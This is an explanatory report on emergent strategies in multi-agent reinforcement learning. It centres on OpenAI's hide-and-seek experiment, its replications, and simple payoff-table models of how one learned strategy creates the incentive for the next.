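# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent training, and why each level depends on the one before

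## Self-play, autocurricula and what "emergent" means

Multi-agent training is machine learning in which several agents learn in the same environment, so each agent's performance depends on what the others do. Engineers have used it to build programs that play games such as Go and StarCraft II, and researchers use it to study competition and cooperation. The agents often learn strategies that nobody specified, and these tend to appear in sequence. One side finds a trick, the other side learns to counter it, and the first side then finds a way around the counter. Such a sequence is harder to explain than to describe, because a later strategy may have depended on the earlier one or may simply have taken longer to learn.

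### Learning a game by playing it

A game as simple as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) can illustrate the basic terms. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action, in this case a program that reads the board and places a cross. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions. In a game this small, the policy could be a table with one move for every board position. The reward is a number the environment returns, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

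Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. One simple method keeps an estimate of how promising each position is. The program usually picks the move that leads to the most promising position, but occasionally plays at random to see positions it would otherwise miss. After a move, it shifts its estimate for the earlier position slightly towards its estimate for the later one. Over many games, the results of wins and losses spread back from the final positions to the opening ones, although nobody tells the program which moves were good. In longer tasks, where rewards arrive at many moments, the usual goal is to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

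What the program learns depends on its opponent. If the opponent tries to fill its own rows and never blocks, the program will learn to fill a row as fast as it can, because that usually wins. The same policy stops winning against an opponent that always blocks. To beat that opponent, the program needs a fork, a position with two open threats, because the opponent can block only one.

Game theorists call the strategy that scores highest against given opponents a best response. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

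BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where πᵢ is player i's strategy, π₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The formula contains no term for good play in general. Change π₋ᵢ and the answer may change with it. If every player's strategy is already a best response to the others', nobody gains by changing alone, and the players are at a Nash equilibrium. Two players who reach that point in noughts and crosses draw every game.

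Noughts and crosses is also a zero-sum game, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses. Adversarial training pits a learner against an opponent whose reward rises as the learner's falls. The opponent can be a different sort of agent with a different job, such as a seeker when the learner is a hider.

Zhang and colleagues define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Other researchers use the term more broadly. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), a study of simulated hide-and-seek, counts populations that evolve against each other as early self-play. This broader sense, which includes separate agents learning at the same time, fits this report's subject better.

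Self-play is appealing because it gives an agent opponents of suitable difficulty. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so would never receive a reward to learn from. Against another beginner, even clumsy ideas sometimes work. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, call this a natural curriculum, because opponents at an agent's own level are about as hard as they should be, whatever that level is.

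### The autocurriculum

A lone learner in a fixed world eventually runs out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid with stones, and a player who has found it by trial and error has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones and the territory they enclose become barriers to black. The game is then ordinary Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board is the same size, so all the new difficulty comes from the other player.

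A practical worry, which Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem", lies behind the example. If an agent can become only as clever as its environment demands, researchers have to keep building richer environments, which is slow work. Machine-learning researchers already knew that an agent can learn skills it would not otherwise learn if a person arranges its tasks in a helpful order, called a curriculum. Leibo and colleagues proposed that learning agents can produce such a sequence for one another just by adapting, and called it an autocurriculum.

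They call each step in the sequence a challenge, which they define as a change in a policy's value relative to other policies. A challenge doesn't have to make things worse. An animal that drifts to an uninhabited island also meets one, because ways of foraging that competition made useless on the mainland become useful there.

Leibo and colleagues use a small two-player game to show how one player creates a challenge for another. As long as the first player sticks to strategy A, the second gets the same payoff whatever it does, so its experience gives it no reason to prefer one policy to another. When the first player switches to strategy B, the second player's options earn different payoffs, and it can learn which is best. Once the second player has learned its best response, the first may have reason to switch again. A blocking opponent makes the same kind of change in noughts and crosses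 by reversing the ranking of "fill a row" and "build a fork".

In the standard account of reinforcement learning, an agent must give up some reward to experiment. Under an autocurriculum, it can keep doing whatever currently earns the most reward and still arrive at new behaviour, because the most rewarding behaviour keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

Leibo and colleagues also separate choosing a strategy from learning to carry it out. In noughts and crosses, a player who decides to block a square only has to mark it. Bansal and colleagues trained agents in a simulated three-dimensional world, where they learned to run, duck, tackle and fool their opponents, behaviour the researchers describe as "far more complex than the environment itself". In a world like this, with bodies and physics, an agent whose best response is to block must still discover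 the sequence of movements that makes up a block. Leibo and colleagues call the rule that produces those movements an implementation policy. They stress that random behaviour is unlikely to produce a useful complex action, and that the odds get worse as the action gets more complex. Agents may therefore lack a strategy because it isn't yet advantageous, or because they can't find the movements it requires by trial and error.

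According to *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), how long an autocurriculum can run is limited in theory only by the range of strategies the environment allows and the agents' capacity to learn. In noughts and crosses, it reaches that limit after a few steps. Leibo and colleagues offered the autocurriculum only as a hypothesis, and they noted that the same challenges can recur in games like rock-paper-scissors.

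The reasoning comes from biology. Dawkins and Krebs's 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species* described how an adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, changes the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, which may evolve a counter-adaptation. If each keeps responding to the other, the result can be runaway escalation. The paper also listed ways the escalation could stop, including extinction, a standoff in which both sides sit at a local optimum, and endless cycling. In 1994 Karl Sims simulated this kind of competition. He evolved the bodies and nervous systems of virtual creatures together and had the creatures compete in pairs for a cube. Some shoved their rival away, and others covered the cube with their bodies. Minor adjustments defeated some counter-strategies within a few generations, while others kept winning until the losing species evolved something further,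 which in at least one run it never did.

By then self-play had already had its best-known early success in a board game with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that was playing some of the world's best human players by late 1991. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the program's neural network started from random weights and learned by choosing the moves for both sides. Its first games could last hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played at a strong intermediate level. A later version, with some hand-designed inputs added, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Tesauro attributed part of the program's success to the dice, which forced the network into varied positions. He warned that without them,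 a program that plays itself may reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks sound because its only opponent uses it too.

### Which behaviour counts as emergent

For agents that train together, it is useful to call a behaviour emergent if the reward function neither specifies it nor directly rewards it. In noughts and crosses, a program is rewarded for getting three in a row, so completing a row is not emergent. Building a fork, which creates two open threats at once, is emergent because the threats earn no reward themselves and the program makes them only because they lead to wins. The agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* likewise had no explicit incentive to use tools, but competition created one.

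The boundary between emergent and directly rewarded behaviour is not perfectly sharp. Sims's scoring formula gave a creature more points the further its rival ended up from the cube, so shoving the rival away was close to being directly rewarded. Several creatures also learned to bat the cube aside with one arm and catch it with the other, which the formula did not specify. A behaviour does not have to be surprising to count as emergent. Forks in noughts and crosses are emergent, even though anyone who knows the game expects them.

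The word "emergent" also appears in a separate debate about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) applied it to abilities that small models lack and large ones have, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found this to be the most common definition in the academic literature. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. They add that researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are, since some look gradual under a more continuous measure of success. These comparisons are between separate models of different sizes, whereas in multi-agent training the network can stay the same size throughout while the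 other agents' behaviour changes.

People also call a pattern emergent when it belongs to a group but to none of its members. Each bird in a flock keeps its distance from its neighbours, lines up with them and stays close, and the flock as a whole steers round obstacles. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) defines this idea formally. Let F be true of behaviour that meets the designer's specification. Behaviour is then emergent when F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ), meaning that checking the joint behaviour π gives a different result from checking each agent's policy on its own. In one test, two agents had to pass through the same bottleneck between two rooms to reach their targets. The researchers trained each agent alone, so no exchange of strategy and counter-strategy could begin, and performance dropped when they ran the agents together.

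Much current work on groups of language-model agents concerns patterns of this second kind. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) followed 50 agents with personas and memories as they communicated across three social platforms. The agents had no goal, so a training process would have had no success or failure to reward. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that such populations spontaneously develop shared conventions, and that researchers can predict the collective behaviour from that of the individual agent. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the view of Altmann and colleagues that nobody can derive an emergent property from the individual policies alone. A definition based on the reward avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what an observer can predict.

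Krakauer and colleagues would probably object to that definition too. They want to keep "emergence" for cases where a system acquires a new, compressed description that still predicts what it does, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. They note that when a system adapts, "trained" or "learned" is often enough to describe what happened. By their standard, a fork is learned but not emergent. The objection is fair, but the reward-based sense is much weaker than theirs, since it means only that the designers did not ask for the behaviour.

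### When one strategy follows another

A level is one distinct learned strategy in a sequence, such as blocking or forking. A behavioural stack is a sequence of levels in which the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Calling a sequence a stack is therefore a causal claim, and the order of the levels doesn't establish it, because one level can follow another without depending on it.

TD-Gammon shows why the order in which skills appear is weak evidence that each depends on the one before. In its first few thousand games, the network learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed enemy checkers and not leaving its own exposed. Subtler ideas arrived after several tens of thousands of games. Each side's simple tactics may have forced the other to refine its play, but the order has another possible explanation. Tesauro noticed that a linear function of the board can express all the early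 concepts. Such a function is a weighted sum in which an exposed checker always has the same weight. The later concepts depend on context. For example, holding a certain point on the board helps early in the game but hurts once the other checkers are home. Tesauro observed that neural networks often learn the linear part of a task first. They also do this in ordinary training, where there is no opponent to adapt to, so the same order could have appeared without any dependence between the levels.

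Tesauro also suggested that the simple strategy, already better than a typical human beginner's, may have given the network a useful starting point for learning the harder concepts. If so, the harder concepts did depend on the simple strategy, but because it helped the network find them, not because of pressure from an opponent. The training record fits either account.

The final policy is no better a guide, since a strategy can help an agent learn later ones and then disappear. Leibo and colleagues recount that AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program that learned by self-play, rediscovered several standard human sequences of moves, then dropped some of them in favour of new variations. Nobody could tell from the finished program whether it had needed to learn the old sequences to find the new variations.

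The case for dependence looks stronger for forks in noughts and crosses, because the payoffs can be worked out. Against an opponent that never blocks, a fork gains almost nothing over a single row. Forking therefore depends on an opponent that blocks, but that opponent need not have learned to block. A programmer could write it by hand, and a learner that faced it would still have every reason to find forks. To find out which kind of dependence a given sequence has, if any, someone has to remove the earlier strategy and check whether the later one still appears.

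## Hide-and-seek: six strategies in a fixed order

The best-known such sequence comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran in 2019. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes six strategies that appeared one after another as each team learned to counter the other. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, sped it up and changed its rules, so there is some evidence on how consistently the strategies appear in that order.

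### The game

Two teams play on a flat floor with randomly placed walls. There are one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. At each time step, every hider receives +1 if the seekers can't see any hiders and −1 if a seeker can see even one. The seekers receive the opposite. Each episode, or complete game, lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), neither team receives a reward and the seekers cannot move, so the hiders have time to run off or rearrange the room. Over the remaining 144 steps, a hider's total reward can range from −144 to +144.

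The only other part of the reward is a penalty for going too far outside the play area. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so anything they learn to do with one is emergent.

Each agent has a round body and moves by applying a force to itself. It can also turn, grab the nearest object and drag it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent receives the positions of objects and other players only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the view. A ring of 30 range sensors also measures the distance to nearby surfaces.

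The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. In the reported runs, all hiders and seekers shared one policy network, although each acted on its own observations and memory. A seeker could therefore use anything the network had learned from the hiders' experience. When the researchers gave every agent a separate policy, all six strategies still appeared, but training needed more episodes.

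### From chasing to surfing

The first level involves no objects. Seekers learn to chase, and hiders learn to run away.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to build shelters. They drag boxes together or against existing walls during the preparation phase, lock them in place and stay inside. Seekers can't move boxes the hiders have locked, so a finished shelter can keep the hiders out of sight for all 144 scored steps.

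The seekers took another 75 million episodes to find a way into the shelters. A shelter has walls but no roof, so a seeker can drag a ramp to the wall, climb it and drop inside. The hiders took only about 10 million more episodes to respond. They began using part of the preparation phase to move the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and lock them there.

The sequence continued for two more levels, although Baker and colleagues had expected it to end here because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned what the researchers call box surfing. A seeker drags an unlocked box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, moves onto the box and rides it to the shelter to get over the wall. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building, including the boxes they didn't need.

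Surfing would not work in the real world. A person standing on a crate can't drive it along by pushing with their feet, because the crate pushes back on them equally hard and the two forces cancel out. In the simulator, an agent's force acts on its own body whether or not it is touching the ground, and no other object receives an opposite push. When the agent grabs the box, the two are tied together, so a force F on the agent moves both with an acceleration of roughly (F − f)/(m + M), where f is the friction between the box and the floor and m and M are the masses of the agent and the box. The environment therefore allowed agents to ride boxes, although the designers had not planned it.

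OpenAI wrote on its website that the team "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies. Agents also found other loopholes. Some hiders exploited the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area, and some seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running from the right angle at a ramp against a wall. Before the researchers added the penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and kept running. None of these became a level in the main sequence, but they suggest that the simulator allowed more than the six strategies.

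The time between levels varies widely. Ramp defence followed ramp use after 10 million episodes, while surfing took about 270 million more. Ramp defence probably came quickly because the hiders could already drag and lock boxes, and only had to do the same to ramps. Surfing requires a seeker to carry out several steps in the right order, most of which bring no reward on their own. Anyone who had stopped training at 300 million episodes would have counted four levels and could reasonably have concluded that the agents would develop no new strategies.

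These timings are approximate. Ramp defence is listed above at 110 million episodes, but Baker and colleagues also report that their default training run reached it after 132.3 million. That run took 34 hours and about 31.7 billion simulated steps.

The researchers could not identify the levels from the reward alone, because in a zero-sum game a flat reward curve may mean that both teams have stopped learning or that they are improving at the same rate. They also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, both during the preparation phase and after it. Ramp defence, for example, appears as a rise in the number of ramps locked before the seekers can move.

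### Why some runs stop early

In the full version of the game, the researchers varied the layout, teams, boxes, walls and starting positions from episode to episode. As they held more of these features constant, fewer of the six levels appeared, and the most restricted versions produced only two. In some of these runs, the agents learned cruder strategies instead, such as hiders running away while holding a box in front of them as a shield.

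Varied layouts probably help because an agent first has to discover a new skill by chance. A seeker that has never climbed a ramp is most likely to do so by accident when a ramp starts next to a shelter. If layouts vary enough, some will place a ramp there, whereas a fixed layout may not.

The amount of experience used for each update mattered too. Baker and colleagues measured it in chunks of ten consecutive steps and used 64,000 chunks by default. Halving this to 32,000 made little difference to the number of episodes the agents needed to reach ramp defence, although training took more time. Runs with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks "never converged", according to the paper. According to the more careful account on OpenAI's website, these runs never reached ramp defence in their allotted number of episodes, so they might have reached it with more.

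During training, the critic had information about the whole environment, including things hidden from the agent whose reward it was predicting. When the researchers restricted the critic to what the agent could see, the agents learned to use ramps but not to defend against them. One plausible explanation is that locking a ramp earns a reward only much later, when a seeker out of sight fails to get in. A critic with information about the ramp and the seekers can predict a higher reward for the hiders as soon as the ramp is locked.

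Changing the batch size or the critic does not change the rules of the game. Locking a ramp protects a shelter just as well when the critic has a restricted view, and the hiders would have received more reward if they had done it. These runs show that agents can fail to learn a level even when it would increase their reward. The randomisation results are harder to interpret, because a different set of layouts can change both how much reward a strategy brings and how easily agents find it.

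Small design choices could also make training much longer. Baker and colleagues give as examples the minimum number of elongated boxes and whether a lock belongs to a whole team or a single agent.

### Whether skills grew along with the levels

The researchers used five tasks to test whether an agent that has reached box surfing is more capable in general than one that has only learned to build shelters. In one, the agent could not move. It watched objects disappear to the left or right and had to predict how many had gone each way. In the others, it had to find a box, lock it and return to where it had started; lock several boxes in an order it wasn't told; move boxes to marked positions; and build a shelter around a cylinder.

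The researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents previously trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups at returning to their starting point, locking boxes in order and moving boxes to marked positions. They did slightly worse than the count-based agents at counting objects. At shelter construction, which they had practised for millions of episodes, they reached the same final reward as the count-based agents but took slightly longer.

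The team also ran the tests on agents saved at each level. Later agents were better at the tasks that required moving around and remembering what they had seen. Performance on the two construction tasks was barely related to level, and counting ability seemed to appear and disappear from one level to another.

The later levels may have mostly taught agents when to use their existing skills, without making them better at moving objects. The tests can't establish this, because an agent may have a skill that it can't easily apply to a new task. Baker and colleagues favour this second explanation, and think the agents' skills were too entangled with the game to adjust with a small amount of extra training. Under either explanation, the six levels of strategy don't correspond to six increases in general ability.

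Competition shaped how the agents used objects, because the position of a box could affect their reward in hide-and-seek. When the researchers removed the game and rewarded agents only for exploring, the agents moved boxes around with no obvious purpose. OpenAI reports that this became more pronounced as the description of the environment's state grew more complex, because there were more ways for a state to count as new.

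### A different objective, a different first move

The same study also includes games with other objectives. In one, hiders could earn an extra reward from food. The most informative result came from another, in which hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They trapped the seekers instead of building a large fort around the food, though a fort was an obvious plan and would have resembled the shelters that hiders built around themselves in the original game.

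Both plans keep the seekers away from the food, so either could work. The result suggests that agents with boxes and enough training don't always go through the same stages. Shelters come early in hide-and-seek because the hiders need protecting. With a different objective, the seekers face a different obstacle, and there may be no shelter for them to climb into. The order of the six levels in hide-and-seek is therefore only limited evidence about what the same agents would learn in another game.

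### Repeating the experiment

Few groups have the resources to rerun the full game. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, did so on a large-scale training system they built themselves, using the same environment, network and training settings as the original study. The other training systems they tried could not handle batches of the required size. The same first four levels appeared in the same order, from chasing to ramp locking, and the agents reached the fourth up to five times faster. The paper does not report surfing. It shares an author, Yi Wu, with the original, so it isn't a fully independent replication, but it shows that the first four levels don't depend on OpenAI's own training software.

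Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the play area but kept the episodes at 96 steps. With the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to learn to lock the ramps. The hiders had to search a larger space for objects in the same time, so the strategy was harder to discover and to carry out.

Two further studies used a smaller version called the quadrant game, which the original team had designed for experiments that need less compute. It has a room in one corner with one or two doors. Agents go through only four levels: they learn to run and chase, then hiders barricade themselves in with boxes, then seekers climb in with a ramp, and finally hiders drag the ramp inside before they close the doors.

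In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) obtained all four levels with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. Their method often starts an episode from a position that agents have reached before, choosing positions where the critics' predictions are changing quickly or differ from one another. While the hiders are learning to build, for example, it tends to choose positions with a hider already close to a box.

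Chen and colleagues explain the advantage with a chain of n rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which the first player scores only by winning every round. Random play succeeds with probability 1/3ⁿ, so a learner that always starts from the first round needs on the order of 3ⁿ samples. If it can practise the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the number of samples grows only in proportion to n. In hide-and-seek, agents likewise spend much of ordinary training reaching positions where they can learn something new. But Chen and colleagues restarted only from positions the agents had already visited, so a seeker could not practise against a finished barricade until some hider had built one. Their result shows that the wait between levels can be shortened, but not that a level can be skipped.

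Measuring how reliably the levels appear takes many runs of the same experiment. Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022), in *AutoDIME*, trained agents on the quadrant game with at least eight random seeds per condition. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in a run, so changing it changes those choices but not the rules. Ingmar Kanitscheider had worked on the original study. He and Edwards made the quadrant game harder by widening the play area from 6 to 9 metres. They reasoned that agents discover new uses for an object when they happen to move it in a helpful way, and that this happens less often in a larger space. They also doubled the episode length to give agents time to cross the larger area.

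In the baseline condition, the boxes and the ramp started in random positions. In the other conditions, another learning agent, the teacher, chose the positions and earned reward when the players seemed to have something left to learn. The researchers tried three measures of this. Value disagreement is the gap between the predictions of two critics that started with different random weights. Value prediction error is the gap between a critic's prediction and the value it is trained to match. Policy disagreement is the difference between an agent's choices and those of a second network trained to imitate it.

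| How starting positions were chosen | Runs reaching ramp use | Runs reaching ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher, policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher, value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher, value prediction error | 100% | 100% |

Agents in every condition soon learned to chase and to barricade themselves. Whether they progressed further depended largely on luck. With random starting positions, seekers in two runs in five never learned to use ramps, although they faced barricades and had a ramp available. An earlier level may give agents a reason to learn the next one, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

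In every condition, at least as many runs reached ramp use as ramp defence. This would be expected if hiders learn to defend against ramps only after seekers have used them, but the way ramp use was measured weakens this evidence. Kanitscheider and Edwards detected ramp use from the total distance the ramp moved, which also increases when hiders drag the ramp away. If hiders hid the ramp without seekers ever having used it, the run could still have counted as reaching both levels.

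The replication that departs furthest from the original is the least informative about the order of strategies. In *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) gave their agents the ability to fly. A flying seeker has no use for a ramp, so they left ramps out and built rooms with doors and windows that hiders could block. Their agents developed two levels of strategy, chasing and shelter building.

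Kamal and colleagues trained their hiders in four stages of increasing difficulty and rewarded them for closing a door or window, so the shelters were not emergent in the sense used for the OpenAI agents. Hiders trained for 3.3 million steps without the stages only learned to run away. The hiders and seekers also trained largely separately. When the seekers later met hiders that could build shelters, the seekers' reward dropped sharply, and the paper describes no new strategy in response.

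Kamal and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to build shelters far sooner than OpenAI's, but they compare 2.3 million steps with 25 million episodes as if the units were the same. Each episode has 240 steps, so OpenAI's agents took about 6 billion steps. Even the corrected figures are a poor test of the learning method, because Kamal's hiders earned a reward for blocking doors, while OpenAI's had to discover that shelters were useful.

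Prior knowledge can shorten the process further. In a one-against-one version of hide-and-seek in *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), agents built on a pretrained model made shelters by the fourth round of play and used ramps by the tenth.

### What the six levels leave unproved

According to OpenAI, each new strategy creates "a previously nonexistent pressure" on the other team. The payoffs make this convincing for some of the steps. A ramp does little to help a seeker chase hiders across open floor, but it becomes valuable once the hiders are behind a wall. Hiders likewise have little reason to spend preparation time on ramps until seekers start using them.

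It is less clear whether surfing depended on ramp defence. As long as a seeker can drag a ramp straight to the shelter, riding a box there is a slower way to get the same result, so ramp defence may have given the seekers a reason to learn surfing. But surfing is also a long and unlikely series of movements, and the seekers might have needed hundreds of millions of episodes to find it whatever the hiders did. Researchers could test these explanations by preventing the hiders from locking ramps and seeing whether the seekers still learned to surf. Nobody deliberately removed a level in the original study, although researchers have done so in other systems.

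The shared policy network raises a similar problem. Seekers began to drag ramps about 75 million episodes after hiders began to drag boxes, and the same network controlled both teams. The seekers may have needed the shelters as a reason to use ramps, the hiders' practice at moving objects, or both. In the runs with separate policies, the six levels still appeared but took more episodes. The lack of the hiders' practice may have slowed the seekers, or each network may only have had less experience to learn from.

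*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* presents its results as a proof of concept, and its authors doubted that this environment would yield more than the six strategies they found. The main curves average three training runs. Three runs that pass through the same levels show that the sequence can happen more than once, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how often it fails. If each run had only a 50% chance of completing the sequence, all three would still complete it one time in eight.

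## How one strategy makes the next one worth learning

In hide-and-seek, a ramp is useful to a seeker only when the hiders are behind a wall. Ramp use therefore appears to have incentive dependence, where a behaviour earns reward only once an earlier behaviour is present.

What counts is whether the behaviour earns more than the alternatives. Suppose the seekers use strategy C against hiders who use strategy A₀. The hiders then find a new strategy, A, which spreads because it does well against C. Each of the seekers' options may now earn a different amount, including options they have never tried. If strategy B used to earn less than C and now earns more, the seekers have a reason to learn B that they did not have before. In symbols, B depends on A for its incentive when

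u(B, A₀) < u(C, A₀) but u(B, A) > u(C, A),

where u(B, A) is the seekers' payoff from playing B against A. If B also earns more than every other option, it is the seekers' new best response, and the hiders may soon need a reply to it.

The incentive to learn the next strategy usually grows gradually. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that when an agent's behaviour settles, its opponents meet that behaviour more often, and strategies that exploit it become more rewarding.

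### A hide-and-seek game on paper

An invented payoff table can produce a whole sequence of strategies. The hiders choose a row and the seekers choose a column. Each number is the hiders' score, and the seekers receive 1 minus that score.

| Hiders' strategy | Against Chase | Against Ramp | Against Surf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Fort | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fort with ramps locked | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
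| Everything locked | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Locking things takes time, so against seekers who only chase, each extra precaution costs the hiders a little. If u(h, s) is the hiders' score when they play h and the seekers play s, the two best responses are

BR_H(s) = arg max over h of u(h, s)

BR_S(h) = arg max over s of [1 − u(h, s)].

In the table, the hiders look down a column for the largest number and the seekers look along a row for the smallest.

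Iterated best response is a simple procedure for tracing how one strategy leads to the next. One side keeps its strategy while the other switches to its best response. The sides then alternate until neither can gain by switching. The steps below start from Run and Chase.

| Side that moves | Opponents' strategy | Switch | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | Chase | Run to Fort | 0.30 to 0.90 |
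| Seekers | Fort | Chase to Ramp | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| Hiders | Ramp | Fort to Fort with ramps locked | 0.35 to 0.80 |
| Seekers | Fort with ramps locked | Ramp to Surf | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Hiders | Surf | Fort with ramps locked to Everything locked | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| Seekers | Everything locked | None | 0.25 |

The strategies stop changing because the seekers now get 0.25 whatever they do, and the hiders would score lower if they changed anything while the seekers surf. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The hiders end up with 0.75, down from 0.90 when forts were new, because they now spend time on locks they wouldn't need against seekers that chase.

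Because of the tie, the seekers lose nothing by surfing less, which makes this stopping point less secure than it looks. Locking everything remains the hiders' best choice as long as the seekers surf in at least 30% of games. If the seekers surfed less often than that and went back to chasing in the other games, the hiders would do better with a plain fort, and the sequence could start again.

Without the last row, the hiders' best response to surfing would be to run, which scores 0.45. The seekers would then go back to chasing and the hiders to building forts, and the same six strategies would repeat indefinitely. Bichler and Durmann (2025) also note in *Agentic Markets*, a survey of learning agents in markets, that learning in games can converge to an equilibrium, cycle or become chaotic.

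### Which strategies need which

Against hiders who run, the seekers in this game earn 0.70 by chasing, 0.60 by using ramps and 0.55 by surfing. Because chasing earns more, they have no incentive to adopt ramps or surfing until forts exist.

Learning agents rarely switch strategies all at once, so whether ramps are worth learning depends on how common forts have become. If the hiders build forts in a fraction p of games and run in the others, the seekers earn 0.70 − 0.60p by chasing and 0.60 + 0.05p by using ramps. Ramps become the better choice once p passes 2/13, or about 15%. The threshold for surfing is lower. If all hiders build forts, surfing beats ramps once more than 10% of them lock their ramps.

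For hiders, by contrast, incentives alone do not prevent skipping levels. Against chasing seekers, locking everything scores 0.75 and running scores 0.30, so locking everything would have been a large improvement from the first game. Iterated best response takes hiders to the plain fort first only because it always picks the best option, and a plain fort scores 0.90. A learner that improves by trial and error may settle on whichever improvement it happens to find.

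If the hiders found the fully locked fort first, the seekers would have no reason to learn to use ramps or to surf, since every strategy would score 0.25. The hiders might later discover that they can leave out the locks and score 0.90 against chasers, which would make ramps worth learning. If hiders in a real experiment reliably go through the intermediate defences, the explanation probably has to include how hard each defence is to find as well as how well it scores.

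Deleting a strategy from the table and tracing the replies again shows whether later strategies depend on it. Without ramp use, the seekers answer the first forts by surfing, which earns them 0.60 instead of 0.10. So surfing doesn't need ramp use to come first, even though it came later in the original sequence. Deleting forts with locked ramps instead makes the hiders answer ramp use by locking everything, and surfing never appears. When ramp use is available, surfing needs ramp locking to come first, but only because ramp use works slightly better than surfing against an ordinary fort.

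To find out whether surfing depended on ramp defence in OpenAI's game, we would need to compare how well surfing and ordinary ramp use work against a shelter while the ramps can still be moved. Invented payoffs can show why this comparison matters, but we can't use them to work out its result.

### Working out the replies in advance

Trained agents go through such a sequence of strategies by playing the game. A person facing an unfamiliar game can work through some of it in their head, which economists model as level-k reasoning. A level-0 player acts without considering what the opponent will do. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

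In a standard illustration, players each guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is about 50, so a level-1 player guesses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Higher levels bring the guess closer to 0, the game's equilibrium.

The hide-and-seek table assumes that level-0 hiders run and level-0 seekers chase. Hiders at levels 1 and 2 only build a fort, those at levels 3 and 4 also lock the ramps, and those at level 5 lock everything. Seekers use ramps at levels 2 and 3 and surf at levels 4 and 5. The k in "level-k" counts steps of reasoning, so it differs from the number of levels in a behavioural stack.

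The strategies come in the same order as under iterated best response, but a reasoner doesn't have to wait for each one to appear in play. A level-5 hider can lock everything in its first game, before any seeker has touched a ramp, because it has worked out what the seekers would eventually do. To do this, it needs to know the payoffs in advance. The hide-and-seek agents started without that knowledge and learned from the rewards they received, so seekers had to start using ramps before hiders could get any extra reward for locking them.

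### When the problem comes from inside the group

Hiders and seekers have opposed interests. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that arms races of this kind produce only limited innovation, because as players of a two-player zero-sum game improve, the policies worth playing shrink to a few that beat one another in a cycle. They think longer sequences are possible when agents can also gain by cooperating. In a lasting relationship, for example, agents benefit from returning favours. That makes cheating worthwhile, which makes it worthwhile to detect cheats, and then to evade detection.

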